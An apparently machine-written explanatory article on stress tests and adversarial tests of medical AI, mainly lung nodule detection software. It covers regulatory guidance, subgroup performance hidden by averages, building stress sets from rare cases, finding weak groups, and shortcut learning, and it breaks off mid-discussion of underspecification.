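# Stress testing and adversarial testing of medical AI

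## What the two tests are, and what average accuracy leaves out

Medical AI is software that learns patterns from patient data and applies them to new patients. It may mark suspicious spots on a scan, warn of an oncoming infection, or answer clinical questions in text. Before doctors use such a product, its maker runs it on past cases with known answers and reports how often it was right. A product can score well and still miss half the patients with a rare form of the disease, or give a different answer when a scan is slightly noisier than usual. Developers and regulators use two kinds of test to find such failures. A stress test runs the software on rare or special real cases to find where it stops working on patients unlike the ones it learned from. An adversarial test runs it on deliberately altered or generated inputs to find how much change it withstands.

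Software that detects lung nodules on CT scans is a good example because regulators have described in some detail how its makers should test it. A lung nodule is a small spot of denser tissue in the lung. Most are harmless, but a few are early cancers. *人工智能辅助检测医疗器械（软件）临床评价注册审查指导原则* (2023), a Chinese guideline on clinical evaluation, includes nodules among the common targets of detection software, which marks or highlights a possible lesion and leaves the doctor to decide what to do about it. *肺结节CT图像辅助检测软件注册审查指导原则* (2024), a guideline for nodule software, gives a typical intended use (the patients, users, equipment and purpose for which a regulator approves a device). In its example, the software recognises nodules of 4 mm and larger on chest CT for trained physicians, who may not base a decision on it alone.

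### How a maker builds and checks a device

The maker first collects scans from hospitals, strips out the names and has radiologists mark the nodules. Under *医学影像人工智能辅助工具性能验证规范* (冯, 2026), a verification standard from a Xi'an standards association, at least two radiologists should mark each scan independently, and a senior colleague settles any disagreement. Biopsy reports, surgical records and long follow-up take priority over opinion on questions of diagnosis. The resulting answers form the reference standard, against which the maker later scores the software.

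The maker then divides the marked scans into three sets. The algorithm computes its internal parameters on the training set, and developers use the tuning set to pick the settings that training does not fix, such as the size of the network. They keep the test set closed until the end, then use it to measure performance. Machine-learning papers usually call the tuning set a validation set. Chinese regulators dropped that name in *深度学习辅助决策医疗器械软件审评要点*, their review points for deep-learning decision software, because "validation" of a medical device already means showing that it meets its users' needs. The three sets must not share cases, and 冯 also bars a maker from training on one scan of a person and testing on another.

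Under *深度学习辅助决策医疗器械软件审评要点*, the training set should be balanced, while the tuning and test sets should match the mix of patients in the clinic. A developer may therefore give the algorithm extra examples of a rare nodule type, but the test set should contain that type about as rarely as radiologists see it. 冯 likewise wants the test set to follow real incidence. Testers working to that standard also exclude incomplete scans, badly compressed scans and scans with artefacts too severe for any doctor to read. They keep some look-alike lesions and some patients with implants or past surgery. Even so, an ordinary test set consists mostly of typical patients and clean images, so it is well suited to estimating average accuracy but not to finding exceptions.

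The clinical study comes last. Chinese regulators prefer that it compare the software with an approved product of the same kind or with the clinical reference standard. Where neither is practical, the maker can compare doctors who use the software with doctors who work without it. The study should take place at different hospitals from those that supplied most of the training data. For high-risk software, which includes nodule detection, the regulators expect a trial in principle. They let makers supplement it with historical records when patients from an uncommon subgroup (cases that share some feature) would take too long to enrol.

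### The basic measures

Suppose a test set holds scans of 1,000 people, 100 of whom have a nodule. The software flags 90 of those 100, so its sensitivity, the share of diseased cases it detects, is 90%. Of the 900 people without a nodule, it flags 45 and clears 855, so its specificity, the share of healthy cases it clears, is 95%. Both figures depend on the threshold, the score a scan needs to be flagged. If the maker lowers it, the software catches more nodules but also raises more false alarms. The AUC, the area under the curve that plots this trade-off, does not depend on any one threshold. It is the probability that the software scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

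A scan can contain several nodules, and doctors need to know where they are, so makers also count nodule by nodule. Under one standard, a detection is correct when the software's region and the radiologists' region overlap enough, commonly when the area they share is at least half of the area they cover together. Specificity makes little sense at this level because nobody can count the places in a lung where there is no nodule, so testers report false alarms per scan instead.

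All of this describes performance on one set of cases. Generalisation is how well a model performs on patients, sites and equipment that it was not trained on. A distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use. For example, there would be a distribution shift if a rural screening programme with older scanners used nodule software trained on outpatients at three large city hospitals. *Chest radiographs and machine learning* attributes uneven performance between places to differences in imaging equipment, patients and the mix of diseases, and to overfitting, in which an algorithm learns the peculiarities of its training cases as if they were general rules. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial tool that predicts a life-threatening reaction to infection, and whose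 performance varied with the place that used it.

Makers of nodule software check generalisation under *肺结节CT图像辅助检测软件注册审查指导原则* by comparing results on the training, tuning and test sets. This is a weak check if all three sets came from the same hospitals. A small difference between the results then shows that the algorithm did not simply memorise its training scans, but not how well it would perform at another hospital.

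Robustness is how little a model's output changes when its input changes in ways that should not matter. For example, if software marks a nodule on a CT scan, it should still mark it when a technician reconstructs the same scan with a slightly different filter.

### How an average hides a failure

A test set might contain 1,000 cancers, 980 of common types and 20 of rare types, and the software might do far worse on the rare ones.

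| Cancers | Cases | Found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common types | 980 | 931 | 95% |
| Rare types | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 941 | 94.1% |

The software misses half of the rare cancers, but its overall sensitivity is less than one point below the 95% it would have scored if it had detected them as well as the others. The overall figure is a weighted mean, 0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 50%, so a subgroup's shortfall counts only in proportion to the subgroup's size. Here a gap of 45 points lowers the overall figure by only 0.9 points. If the software had missed all 20 rare cancers, its overall sensitivity would still be 93.1%, enough to meet a 90% pass mark. The 0.9-point drop would also be hard to notice, since the confidence interval around a figure from 1,000 cases extends about 1.5 points on each side.

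The same is true of AUC when both groups of cancers are compared with the same healthy cases. If the AUC is 0.98 on the common types and 0.60 on the rare ones, which is close to guessing, the overall AUC is 0.972.

Updates make this problem worse, because a gain in overall accuracy can hide a loss on rare cases. Suppose a new version finds 20 more of the common cancers but misses all 10 of the rare ones that the old version found. Overall sensitivity rises from 94.1% to 95.1%, and anyone who looks only at that number will approve the update.

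Researchers call this hidden stratification. Differences between subsets of patients can exceed 20%, according to *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology*, which links them mainly to uncommon subsets but also to subsets with poor labels or subtle visual features. Published studies often don't report enough for readers to check for such differences. *Enhancing the fairness of AI prediction models by Quasi-Pareto improvement* covers 48 papers on AI that separates benign from malignant thyroid nodules. Of these, 44 reported an AUC only for all patients together or for papillary carcinoma, the type that makes up 85–95% of cases. Only four discussed the less common types, including anaplastic carcinoma, which is the deadliest and accounts for under 1% of cases. Similarly, a typical lung cancer study sorts tissue into the two main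 cancer types and normal lung, so the resulting model has no category for anything else.

Average accuracy doesn't show which patients the errors fall on, and it can hide worse performance even in a large subgroup such as women. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* describes work by Glocker and colleagues on CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays. They set the threshold so that the models raised false alarms on 20% of negative cases overall, then scored each subgroup by its rate of correct detections minus its rate of false alarms. For the label "no finding", the score for women was 6.8–7.8% below the average across subgroups. For pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, the score for Black patients was 10.7–11.6% below that average.

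The obvious remedy is to break the results down by subgroup. Under *肺结节CT图像辅助检测软件注册审查指导原则*, makers of lung nodule software should report detection separately for nodules of 4–5, 5–8, 8–10 and 10–30 mm and for each density type. They should also examine the effect of age, sex, scanner manufacturer and radiation dose. Where performance differs, they must justify the difference and state a limit on use in the instructions. The breakdown works best for sensitivity, because a false alarm has no true size or type. American submissions contain similar analyses by patient group, imaging conditions and disease type, as *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* describes, but these mostly cover subgroups already known to be important.

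Breaking down an ordinary test set by subgroup works only if someone recorded the feature that defines the subgroup and the subgroup is big enough to measure. The example above has only 20 rare cancers, so chance on a single scan can move the result by five percentage points. To learn more, the tester has to collect such cases on purpose.

### What goes into each test, and what comes out

That collection is a stress set, made up of real cases chosen because they are unusual. For nodule software, it might hold rare tumour types, nodules next to surgical scars, or scans from a manufacturer missing from the training data. Because its mix of cases differs from the clinic's, sensitivity on a stress set does not predict how the software will perform in everyday use. But a drop from 95% on the ordinary test set to 50% on the stress set shows that the software generalises poorly to those unusual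 cases.

An adversarial test usually starts with an ordinary case and changes it. A perturbation is a controlled change, such as added noise, a blurred image or a reworded sentence in a patient's history. A worst-case perturbation is a small change that an algorithm has picked as the most likely to cause an error, and an input changed this way is an adversarial example. The tester counts how many answers changed and measures how strong the perturbation had to be to change them. Testers can also produce whole new images with a generative model, a program that makes artificial data, and these count as adversarial examples too if they are meant to make the software err.

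Altered cases take little work to label because the radiologists' original marks still apply, as long as the alteration doesn't change the right answer. Noise strong enough to hide a 4 mm nodule does change it. An image that a program generated from scratch has no earlier marks, so somebody has to check it.

If f(x) is the software's answer on scan x and y is the true answer, a stress test estimates how often f(x) = y when x comes from unusual patients. A perturbation test, in its simplest form, estimates how often f(x + δ) = f(x), where δ is a change to the scan that should not affect the answer. This test does not use y, so software can pass it by giving stable but wrong answers. For example, a program that never marks anything would pass every perturbation test of this form.

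Some made-up scores show how each failure can occur without the other. Suppose the software flags any scan that scores above 0.50. A rare tumour scores 0.05, or 0.06 with added noise, so the answer is stable but the software misses the tumour both times. A common nodule scores 0.52, or 0.48 with the same noise, so the software finds it only on the original scan. If a stress set contained only abnormal scans that scored 0.52, the software would flag them all on the stress test but could miss them all after a little noise.

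The first pattern occurs in practice. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) examines medical language models, which answer questions in text. Heavily compressing a model to make it smaller can leave it so poor at extracting information that it barely responds to changes in the input. Its answers then rarely flip, which makes it look stable. Testers who report a flip rate should therefore report accuracy next to it.

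Conversely, even a very large stress set of real images will not contain the combinations of tiny pixel changes that an attack algorithm can try, because no scanner would produce them. Passing a test on simple image changes also doesn't show that software will cope with a new hospital. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) points out that testing with brightness changes, flips and rotations can overestimate robustness, because developers use the same changes to multiply their training images. The paper proposes generating an image of how the same patient would have looked on, say, a different scanner, because matched real patients are hard to find. This method is on the border between the two tests, since the generated images make it an adversarial test but the tester wants to learn about generalisation.

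### Other meanings of the same words

A test's name is a poor guide to its content, so it is safer to check the inputs. For software engineers, a stress test is a load test. Adobe's *艰难的一天* ("tough day") tool, for example, puts a heavy load on a web server, 85% reading and 15% writing, to find its limits. Makers of medical AI also run load tests to see whether a system stays fast when many doctors use it at once, but these tests don't measure whether the diagnoses are right.

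In much of the research literature, "stress test" refers to altered inputs. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* applies the term "classical stress testing" to contrast changes and rotations. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) uses five stress tests, which involve missing inputs, format changes, altered distractors and substituted images, and averages the results into one robustness score between 0 and 1. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* compares its approach to a cardiac stress test, which reveals heart trouble that does not show at rest. Tidy exam cases correspond to rest, and messy patient narratives to the treadmill. All three papers describe adversarial tests by the definitions above, because the testers changed the inputs. "Device-shift stress tests", a phrase from *Multimodal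 Wearable Biosensing Meets Multidomain AI*, are closer to true stress tests, because they involve a change of sensing hardware.

In reader studies, radiologists read the same scans with and without the software. Organisers often include more diseased or difficult cases than a clinic would see, so that a difference between the two ways of reading shows up with fewer scans. Some call this stress testing. The cases are real, but the studies mainly measure the doctor using the software. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics*, a review of AI for animal medicine, reports no consensus on what stress testing includes. Some researchers tie it to underspecification, in which several models all do well on the training data but do poorly on real-world data.

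"Adversarial" often has a narrower meaning than the one given here. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a glossary entry from NIST, the American standards institute, defines the field as attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. By that definition, noise from an ageing scanner is not adversarial, because nobody is attacking. The term is broader in *北京市人工智能医疗器械生产质量管理规范检查指南*, a draft inspection guide from Beijing's drug regulator (北京市药品监督管理局). Under its glossary definition, an adversarial test can use either adversarial examples or specially selected data with a different distribution, serving as a "stress data set". The guide's checklist still lists stress tests and adversarial tests separately, as does the nodule guideline.

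"Robustness" is used just as loosely. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) compares two studies of medical image classifiers. One tested a classifier for kidney cancer tissue against six attack algorithms at three strengths each. The other trained a classifier to detect tuberculosis on chest X-rays from one dataset, then tested it on another with a different distribution. The paper counts both as robustness assessments, but the second measured generalisation. 冯's standard includes a similar requirement under robustness, that performance on the same type of examination may not vary by more than 10% between scanner brands. Unless the same patients are scanned on every machine, that figure mixes the effect of the scanner with the effect of differences between patients.

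## Building a stress set from rare and unusual real cases

It is safer to build a stress set by starting from the harm the software could do, working out which patients and scans could lead to that harm, and looking for those cases. If the maker instead uses whatever odd scans its partner hospitals happen to have, the result will depend on what those hospitals kept.

### From hazards to a list of cases

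*肺结节CT图像辅助检测软件注册审查指导原则* includes a table of hazards for nodule software. A missed nodule can delay a diagnosis, and a false alarm can lead to overdiagnosis. Wrong values for a nodule's diameter, position or density can mislead the doctor. For each hazard, the maker asks what sort of scan might cause it. The answers might look like this:

| Hazard | Possible causes | Scans to collect |
|---|---|---|
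| Missed cancer | Rare tumour type, position against a vessel or the chest wall, size close to 4 mm | Carcinoid tumours, cancers in the wall of a cyst, small nodules at the lung's edge |
| False alarm | Scars, old tuberculosis, surgical clips | Patients with healed infections or earlier lung surgery, with and without nodules |
| Wrong diameter | Irregular outline, breathing during the scan | Spiky nodules, scans with slight motion blur |
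| Wrong density type | Thick slices, low dose | Part-solid nodules on 5 mm slices |

Makers can't collect cases for every hazard, so they have to rank the hazards. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, borrow an engineering method called failure modes and effects analysis. Auditors score each hazard for severity, likely frequency and the chance that somebody catches the error in time, then combine the scores. In the paper's example, an audit of software that detects hip fractures on X-rays, the auditors scored severity and frequency from 1 to 4. They left out the third score because staff could not easily have caught most of the errors.

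Rare diseases rank low when the maker multiplies severity by frequency, as engineers often do. A missed carcinoid, a rare lung tumour, might score 4 for severity and 1 for frequency, for a product of 4. A false alarm on a scar might score 2 and 4, for a product of 8. Liu and colleagues use the product only to rank risks and warn against reading it as a measure of safety. For a stress set, it seems wise to keep every hazard of the highest severity, however rare.

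The maker then turns the causes into factors to record for every case: disease subtype, nodule size, age, other diseases, implants, scanner, scanning protocol and image quality. Eight factors with three levels each make 6,561 combinations, too many to fill with rare cases. Most cases should therefore be unusual in only one respect. If the software misses a carcinoid in a patient with a pacemaker on an old scanner, nobody can tell whether the disease subtype, the pacemaker or the scanner was responsible.

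Some combinations of factors still belong in the stress set. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* reports 13 weak groups for a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate, and nine of them involved a combination, such as anaemia with lung disease. *Beyond Size and Growth* (2025) reports that a lung nodule model performed steadily across scanner manufacturers, reconstruction filters, slice thickness, age and sex. Those results cover each factor separately, so the model could still have a weakness confined to a combination, such as old patients scanned with thick slices.

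The maker of a stress set chooses a target number of cases for each rare category and searches until it has enough. *Deep learning for the detection of benign and malignant pulmonary nodules* describes choosing cases this way for a more ordinary test. The researchers took 100 scans from each of two hospitals, divided evenly among early lung cancer, cancer that had spread from elsewhere, benign nodules over 5 mm, and small or no nodules.

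### Four kinds of unusual case

Rare diseases are an obvious choice for a stress set. For nodule software, they include carcinoids, lymphoma that starts in the lung, and deposits from uncommon cancers elsewhere in the body. They test whether the software responds to lesions that were almost absent from its training set. A detector may still find them, because many rare tumours also appear as round spots. Software that sorts nodules into types is more likely to be wrong, because it must put each tumour into one of its existing categories.

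A common disease can also take an unusual form. Adenocarcinoma, the most common lung cancer, usually appears as a nodule but sometimes grows in the wall of an air-filled cyst. Software that detects the nodules but misses the cyst cases has learned only the disease's usual appearance. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found this pattern in a hip fracture model. It detected 98.1% of 643 fractures overall, but 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones and 91.1% of the 81 in one less common position. The two lower rates are imprecise because they reflect only about four and seven missed fractures.

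An unusual patient may have a typical nodule in abnormal surroundings, because they have lost a lobe of the lung or have fibrosis, a curved spine or a pacemaker. Such cases show how much the software depends on a normal background. The set also needs some of these patients without nodules, to measure false alarms. In the hip fracture audit, the error rate was 2.5% overall and 50% in patients with abnormal bones or joints, including some with Paget's disease, which deforms bone.

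Some scans are taken under unusual conditions, such as with thick slices, a very low dose, an old scanner, or a patient who could not hold their breath. Testing on them shows whether the software relies on a certain quality of image. In real scans, though, the effect of image quality is mixed with differences between patients. Scanning the same people twice would avoid this but expose them to extra radiation, so testers often alter existing scans instead.

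### Where the cases come from

A disease registry aims to record every patient with a given diagnosis in a region or country, so it is a good way to find out which hospitals have treated a rare tumour. Registries seldom hold the scans, so the maker has to request them from the hospitals and receives only those that the hospitals kept and agreed to share. Registries also omit tumours that radiologists overlooked and that were never diagnosed, and the software could help most with these.

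Referral centres have the scans and the expertise, but they see the more severe and puzzling cases. This can make a stress test too easy or too hard. A carcinoid that has reached a specialist surgeon may be larger than one in a screening programme, and so easier to detect. A nodule that three other hospitals could not identify is probably harder than average. Test developers can partly correct for this by asking the patient's local hospital for earlier scans, taken when the tumour was smaller and nobody had yet recognised it.

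Archives that pool scans from many hospitals cover a wide range of scanners and patients, but their labels often come from routine work, in which radiologists leave out findings that don't matter for the patient's care. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues checked the labels of MURA, a public collection of bone X-rays marked normal or abnormal. They found that 92% of the images with fractures were labeled abnormal, but only 60% of those with degenerative joint disease were. Someone who searched such an archive by label to build a stress set would miss many examples of the findings that doctors tend not to mention.

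Doctors can also pick cases from their own files. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, assembled 32 cases, mostly orthopaedic, from a clinical team's practice and referral networks to test general-purpose AI assistants. A case qualified if it had a feature that experienced clinicians expected to make pattern matching fail, such as a history that conflicted with the X-ray. Nineteen physicians then reviewed the cases. Such a set is good at provoking errors, but it may leave out less surprising cases, which doctors are more likely to forget.

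Past errors are the easiest cases to obtain. The maker collects nodules that an earlier version missed and false alarms that users reported, and checks that the new version handles them. The old version scores zero on a set of its own misses. A new version will probably score higher even if it is no better overall, because some of those misses were borderline and any retraining would turn a few of them into detections. Past errors are useful for checking that an old fault is gone, but a comparison between versions needs cases chosen without using either version's results.

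Every source of cases is biased in some way, so the maker should record where each case came from. If the software finds nearly all the carcinoids from a referral centre but far fewer of those from ordinary hospitals, its average detection rate won't reflect how well it performs in either setting.

### Settling the true answer and locking the set

A rare tumour needs a biopsy or surgical diagnosis, because few radiologists have seen enough of them to judge by eye. But requiring surgical proof leaves out nodules that looked harmless and stayed the same size for years, because surgeons don't remove them. Accepting long follow-up as proof that a nodule is benign avoids part of this bias. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Differentiation of Malignant and Benign* describes a test of a commercial system on 50 surgically proven cases, chosen from 561 patients who had nodules removed. The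 researchers also excluded anyone with earlier chest surgery, a group that a stress set should include. Sharma and colleagues based each diagnosis on the patient's documented course, including surgical findings and which treatment worked.

For a detection test, somebody must also mark where the nodule is. A radiologist who knows that a tumour later appeared in the left upper lobe may mark a faint smudge there that no one could have called a nodule at the time. The people building the set should record whether a second radiologist, who doesn't know about the later tumour, can also see it.

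The maker then checks the stress set for overlap with training data, and the Chinese guideline asks makers to submit the results. Comparing file names is not enough, because hospitals replace patients' names with codes, and a patient who moved from a local hospital to a referral centre may have two codes. Public collections need extra care because one may be a selection from another. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Soliman, 2026) tested a nodule detector on 21 scans from LIDC-IDRI, but the detector was trained on LUNA16, a selection from LIDC-IDRI, so the test may have included training scans. A maker can compare the images themselves and remove near-identical pairs.

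The maker then locks the set by fixing the list of cases, the true answers, the software version, the threshold and the rule for counting a detection as correct before running the test. A developer who has studied a failed case will usually fix the failure, after which the case no longer measures how the software handles unfamiliar patients. For this reason, Sharma and colleagues published only four of their 32 cases and held back the rest. Makers of nodule software face the same problem after each update and need a supply of fresh cases.

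Results should be broken down by factor, with the number of cases behind each figure. *Tri-Reader* (2026) does this for a nodule detection system. The system missed 21 nodules that all the systems compared with it found, and 17 of these were smaller than 6 mm. But 413 of the 651 nodules in the test were that small, so the rate of such misses was about 4% for small nodules and 2% for larger ones, a real but modest difference. For the rarest groups, a rate may be meaningless, and it is more honest to report a count such as "found 3 of 7".

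### Finding weak groups that nobody listed

So far the stress set covers only weaknesses that somebody thought of. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to find the others. Clinicians can write a fuller list of disease subtypes and label the test cases accordingly, but the list is limited by their knowledge, and a new treatment can make it out of date. They can instead look through the software's errors for a pattern, which takes less labour but depends on the reviewer noticing it. The third way is to have an algorithm search for groups of similar cases.

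The usual algorithm works on features, the long list of numbers into which a neural network turns each image before it gives an answer. Images that resemble each other tend to have similar numbers. A clustering algorithm sorts the test images into groups with similar features, and the tester works out the error rate in each. In the definition from *Domino* (2022), a method on which several later studies build, a group is weak if

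average score inside the group < average score outside it − ε,

where ε is the smallest gap that matters for the application.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried simple clustering on a model that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors had already noticed that it often missed cases without a chest drain, the tube that treats the condition. Its AUC was 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without one, so it did worse on the untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis. Clustering found the same pattern on its own. A drain appeared in 17% of images in the high-error group and 84% in the low-error group. The same procedure found nothing useful on the bone X-rays. Metal hardware, which was easy for the model, appeared in 29% of the high-error group and 26% of the low-error group.

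Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, ran a larger test on a model that detects enlarged hearts. They sorted 22,281 chest X-rays into 15 groups, using the model's own scores and features from a network trained on ordinary photographs. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across these groups, and from 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded details such as age, sex and the direction of the X-ray. Part of the wider gap comes from using the scores to form the groups. One group consisted largely of images that the model flagged, so the model's sensitivity in that group was 98% and its specificity 2%. A tester could produce a similar group by sorting the images by score.

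To see whether the groups had a recognisable meaning, the researchers also compared each one with the recorded details of patients and scans. They described seven of the 15 as partly or wholly "unknown", and the only description of another was that the model had called most of its images positive. Most of the recognisable groups reflected the angle of the X-ray or the presence of devices such as tubes. The groups also changed with the network that supplied the features. Four of the 15 were linked to lung disease when that network had been trained on biomedical images, and none were when the general network was used. An earlier study, *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), found a group of 738 skin lesions, 17 of them malignant, on which a classifier was right only 5% of the time. A failure that large needs attention even if no one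 can identify what the group has in common.

A convincing description of what a group of errors has in common may still be wrong. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students groups of everyday photographs on which an object detector did badly, and asked them to describe what each group had in common. They then tested the detector on new photographs that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than usual. Of the testable descriptions, 73% were correct for groups found by Domino, 49% for groups found by a second algorithm, and 35% for random collections of errors. The three students who saw each group all agreed on its description only a quarter of the time. Nobody knows whether radiologists would do better with scans.

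The descriptions failed partly because these algorithms look for errors. An algorithm might group ten missed nodules that all lie next to scars, even though the software detects most nodules next to scars. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) makes the same criticism and proposes collecting all the examples that fit a description before measuring performance. In the hip fracture audit, the reviewers noticed abnormal bones among the errors, then labelled every abnormal hip in the data, including those the software had read correctly, before calculating the 50% error rate. Liu and colleagues still advise confirming such a finding in a large enough new sample, since the same data were used to identify the problem and to measure it.

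The choice of features also affects which weaknesses a search can find. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training pushes a network to ignore differences such as scanner settings. The network's features may therefore contain little information about the differences that cause its errors. Features from a separate network can help, which may be why the 2026 groups reflected the X-ray's angle so clearly. For nodule software, grouping whole images is also too coarse. *VISLIX* (2025), a tool for object detectors outside medicine, groups missed and false detections by their own appearance and that of their surroundings. In CT scans, this could group false alarms that lie beside surgical clips.

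Rarity is the hardest limit on finding weak groups by clustering. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, trained chest X-ray models to be weak on one group, then checked whether clustering could find it. When side views of enlarged hearts were scarce in training, about six of the ten images that the algorithm placed most firmly in its best group belonged to the weak one. The number rose to nine when the algorithm used only the recorded details of the scan, because those details included the view. When the weakness came from wrong training labels, only three of the seven combinations of inputs did better than simply looking through the errors. The weak group made up 20% of the images in these tests, and raising its share to 30% improved the results in the wrong-label test. A tumour type found in two scans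 in a thousand would not form a group.

Searching patient records avoids the naming problem because each group comes with its definition. The search in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* covered 60,998 hospital stays and 91 features, including illnesses, age and type of admission. It first found the tenth of patients on whom the model did worst, then looked for simple rules that described them. The 13 resulting groups covered conditions such as sepsis and acute respiratory failure. The model's AUC in these groups was 0.81 to 0.93, against 0.986 overall. Some of that drop is expected, because it is harder to rank patients who are all seriously ill. Trying every pair of features instead produced 748 weak groups, too many for clinicians to review. The small groups found also vary from sample to sample. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential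 Performance* (2026) recommends checking them in independent data and testing whether the pattern holds without the smallest groups.

Clinicians and algorithms find different weak groups. A chest physician can name carcinoids and cystic cancers before the software has processed one, but would probably not guess that a chest drain or the direction of an X-ray affects its performance. An algorithmic search can find those technical patterns if they are common enough. A sensible maker would start with the clinicians' list, run a search on a large ordinary set, ask radiologists to explain the weak groups, and collect new cases to test each explanation. Groups that nobody can explain still belong in routine monitoring, but the maker can't deliberately collect more cases of them.

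### Cases outside the intended use

Makers may object that a stress set tests the software on patients it was not approved for. A device for adults should not fail a review because it misses nodules in children, just as a drug for adults should not fail because it lacks a children's dose. Unusual cases are also endless, so a determined tester could build a set that makes any product fail.

The usual reason for including cases that a tool's instructions exclude is that clinicians meet them anyway. A hospital may run nodule software on every chest CT before anyone has checked the patient's history against the exceptions in the instructions. In their audit paper, Liu and colleagues ask auditors to look for mismatches between intended and actual use and to report the resulting errors.

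Much of the dispute depends on whether anyone can recognise the unusual feature before the software runs. Age, a pacemaker and slice thickness are known in advance, so a hospital can route those scans elsewhere. A rare tumour type is diagnosed only after someone has found the nodule. If the approval covers nodules of 4 mm and larger in adults, it therefore covers an adult's undiagnosed 8 mm carcinoid, and the objection that such cases fall outside the approved use fails.

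For features known in advance, the maker can divide the stress set by intended use. Only cases inside the intended use count towards passing, but the maker also reports the others and uses them to write the warnings. Under the Chinese guideline, doctors should be cautious with scans that have severe breathing or metal artefacts, and should not use the software on scans that leave out part of the lungs. A stress test can show whether advising caution is enough for scans with these artefacts.

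Narrowing the intended use can also disadvantage patients. In the hip fracture audit, Liu and colleagues suggest excluding patients with deformed hips if further monitoring confirms the fault, but warn that such exclusions can lead to a two-tier service in which some groups get worse care. If a maker excludes every group on which the software fails, the software will have an excellent record, but patients in those groups won't have access to it.

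## What stress tests on real cases have found

Most published stress tests have found that models do worse on unusual patients, often much worse. How a maker can fix this depends on the cause. If the training set held too few examples of a disease, the maker can collect more. If doctors mislabelled some training images, other doctors can read them again. If poor images caused the errors, the instructions can limit the software to certain scanners. Shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that merely accompanies the disease, is harder to fix because more data from the same hospitals will contain the same feature. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) gives two examples of such features: artefacts peculiar to one site, and traces of care the patient has already received.

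If doctors also do worse on the same cases, the drop is not unique to the software, and the image may not contain enough information for anyone.

### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

The term hidden stratification comes from a study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, whose final version was published in 2020. They trained a pneumothorax model on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Its overall AUC was 0.87, close to the published result for that type of model. A radiologist then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether a chest drain was visible, and 80% had one. The model did much worse on patients without a drain.

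At a threshold that clears half of the healthy cases, the model missed 1% of the pneumothoraces with a drain and 15% of those without. When it flagged an X-ray, it was right 90% of the time if there was a drain and 60% if there was not. Some of the gap between 90% and 60% may arise because a flag is less often right in a group where the disease is less common.

The most likely cause is a shortcut, in which the model scores well by recognising the treatment, a chest drain, instead of the disease. But untreated cases are also often small, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that radiologists commonly miss them. They did not have radiologists read the same X-rays for comparison, so some of the gap may exist because untreated cases are harder to detect. Running the model on patients who have a drain for another reason, such as fluid around the lung, would help separate the two explanations.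 If it raised many false alarms on them, that would show it relies on the drain.

To separate the possible causes, the researchers used everyday photographs, where they could control the training data. They trained a network to recognise 20 broad categories, each made up of five narrower ones that the network was not told about. When they removed three quarters of the dolphins from the training set, accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on all marine mammals fell only from 69% to 65%. When they instead gave a quarter of the dolphins a wrong label, accuracy fell to 73% on dolphins and 67% on all marine mammals. Mountains followed the same pattern, with accuracy falling from 90% to 71% after removal and to 73% after mislabelling. Rarity and label error can therefore each cause a failure that the overall figure mostly hides.

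Rarity alone doesn't make a group hard for a model, though. In the bone X-rays that the same team studied, the model had an AUC of 0.98 on metal implants, which appeared in 11% of the abnormal images, and 0.76 on degenerative joint disease, which appeared in 43%. Metal is bright and has sharp edges, whereas the joint disease is subtle and the hospital radiologists had often left it unmarked.

Deep learning models can also miss subtle signs in mammograms. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* examines networks that classify small regions of mammograms as normal or abnormal. Even after the researchers adjusted for breast density, race and age, the networks were more likely to miss architectural distortion, in which the tissue looks pulled out of shape, often without a visible lump. In the same analysis, neither density nor race was significantly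 linked to missed abnormalities, although density did affect false alarms. Someone comparing the groups one factor at a time could have blamed the wrong factor.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

A model that ignored the drains would have scored lower on the ordinary test set, so training rewards the shortcut. A skin cancer model similarly came to depend on surgical ink, which doctors had used to mark lesions they thought were cancerous. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites that case and contrasts it with a different fault, in which the training data do not determine which clue a model will use.

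A small made-up example shows how this happens. Suppose a photograph of the retina offers two clues to diabetic eye disease. One, a, is the amount of bleeding. The other, b, is a colour tint that, by accident, always matches a in the training photographs. A model might compute

score = w × a + (1 − w) × b,

where w is a weight that it learns. As long as a = b, the score equals a whatever the value of w, so a model that looks only at the bleeding (w = 1) and a model that looks only at the tint (w = 0) get identical results on any test set from the same source. Now a clinic buys a camera that produces no tint, so b = 0. The first model still scores a, and the second scores 0 for every patient. Nothing in the training data favoured one over the other, so w depends on the random values with which training began.

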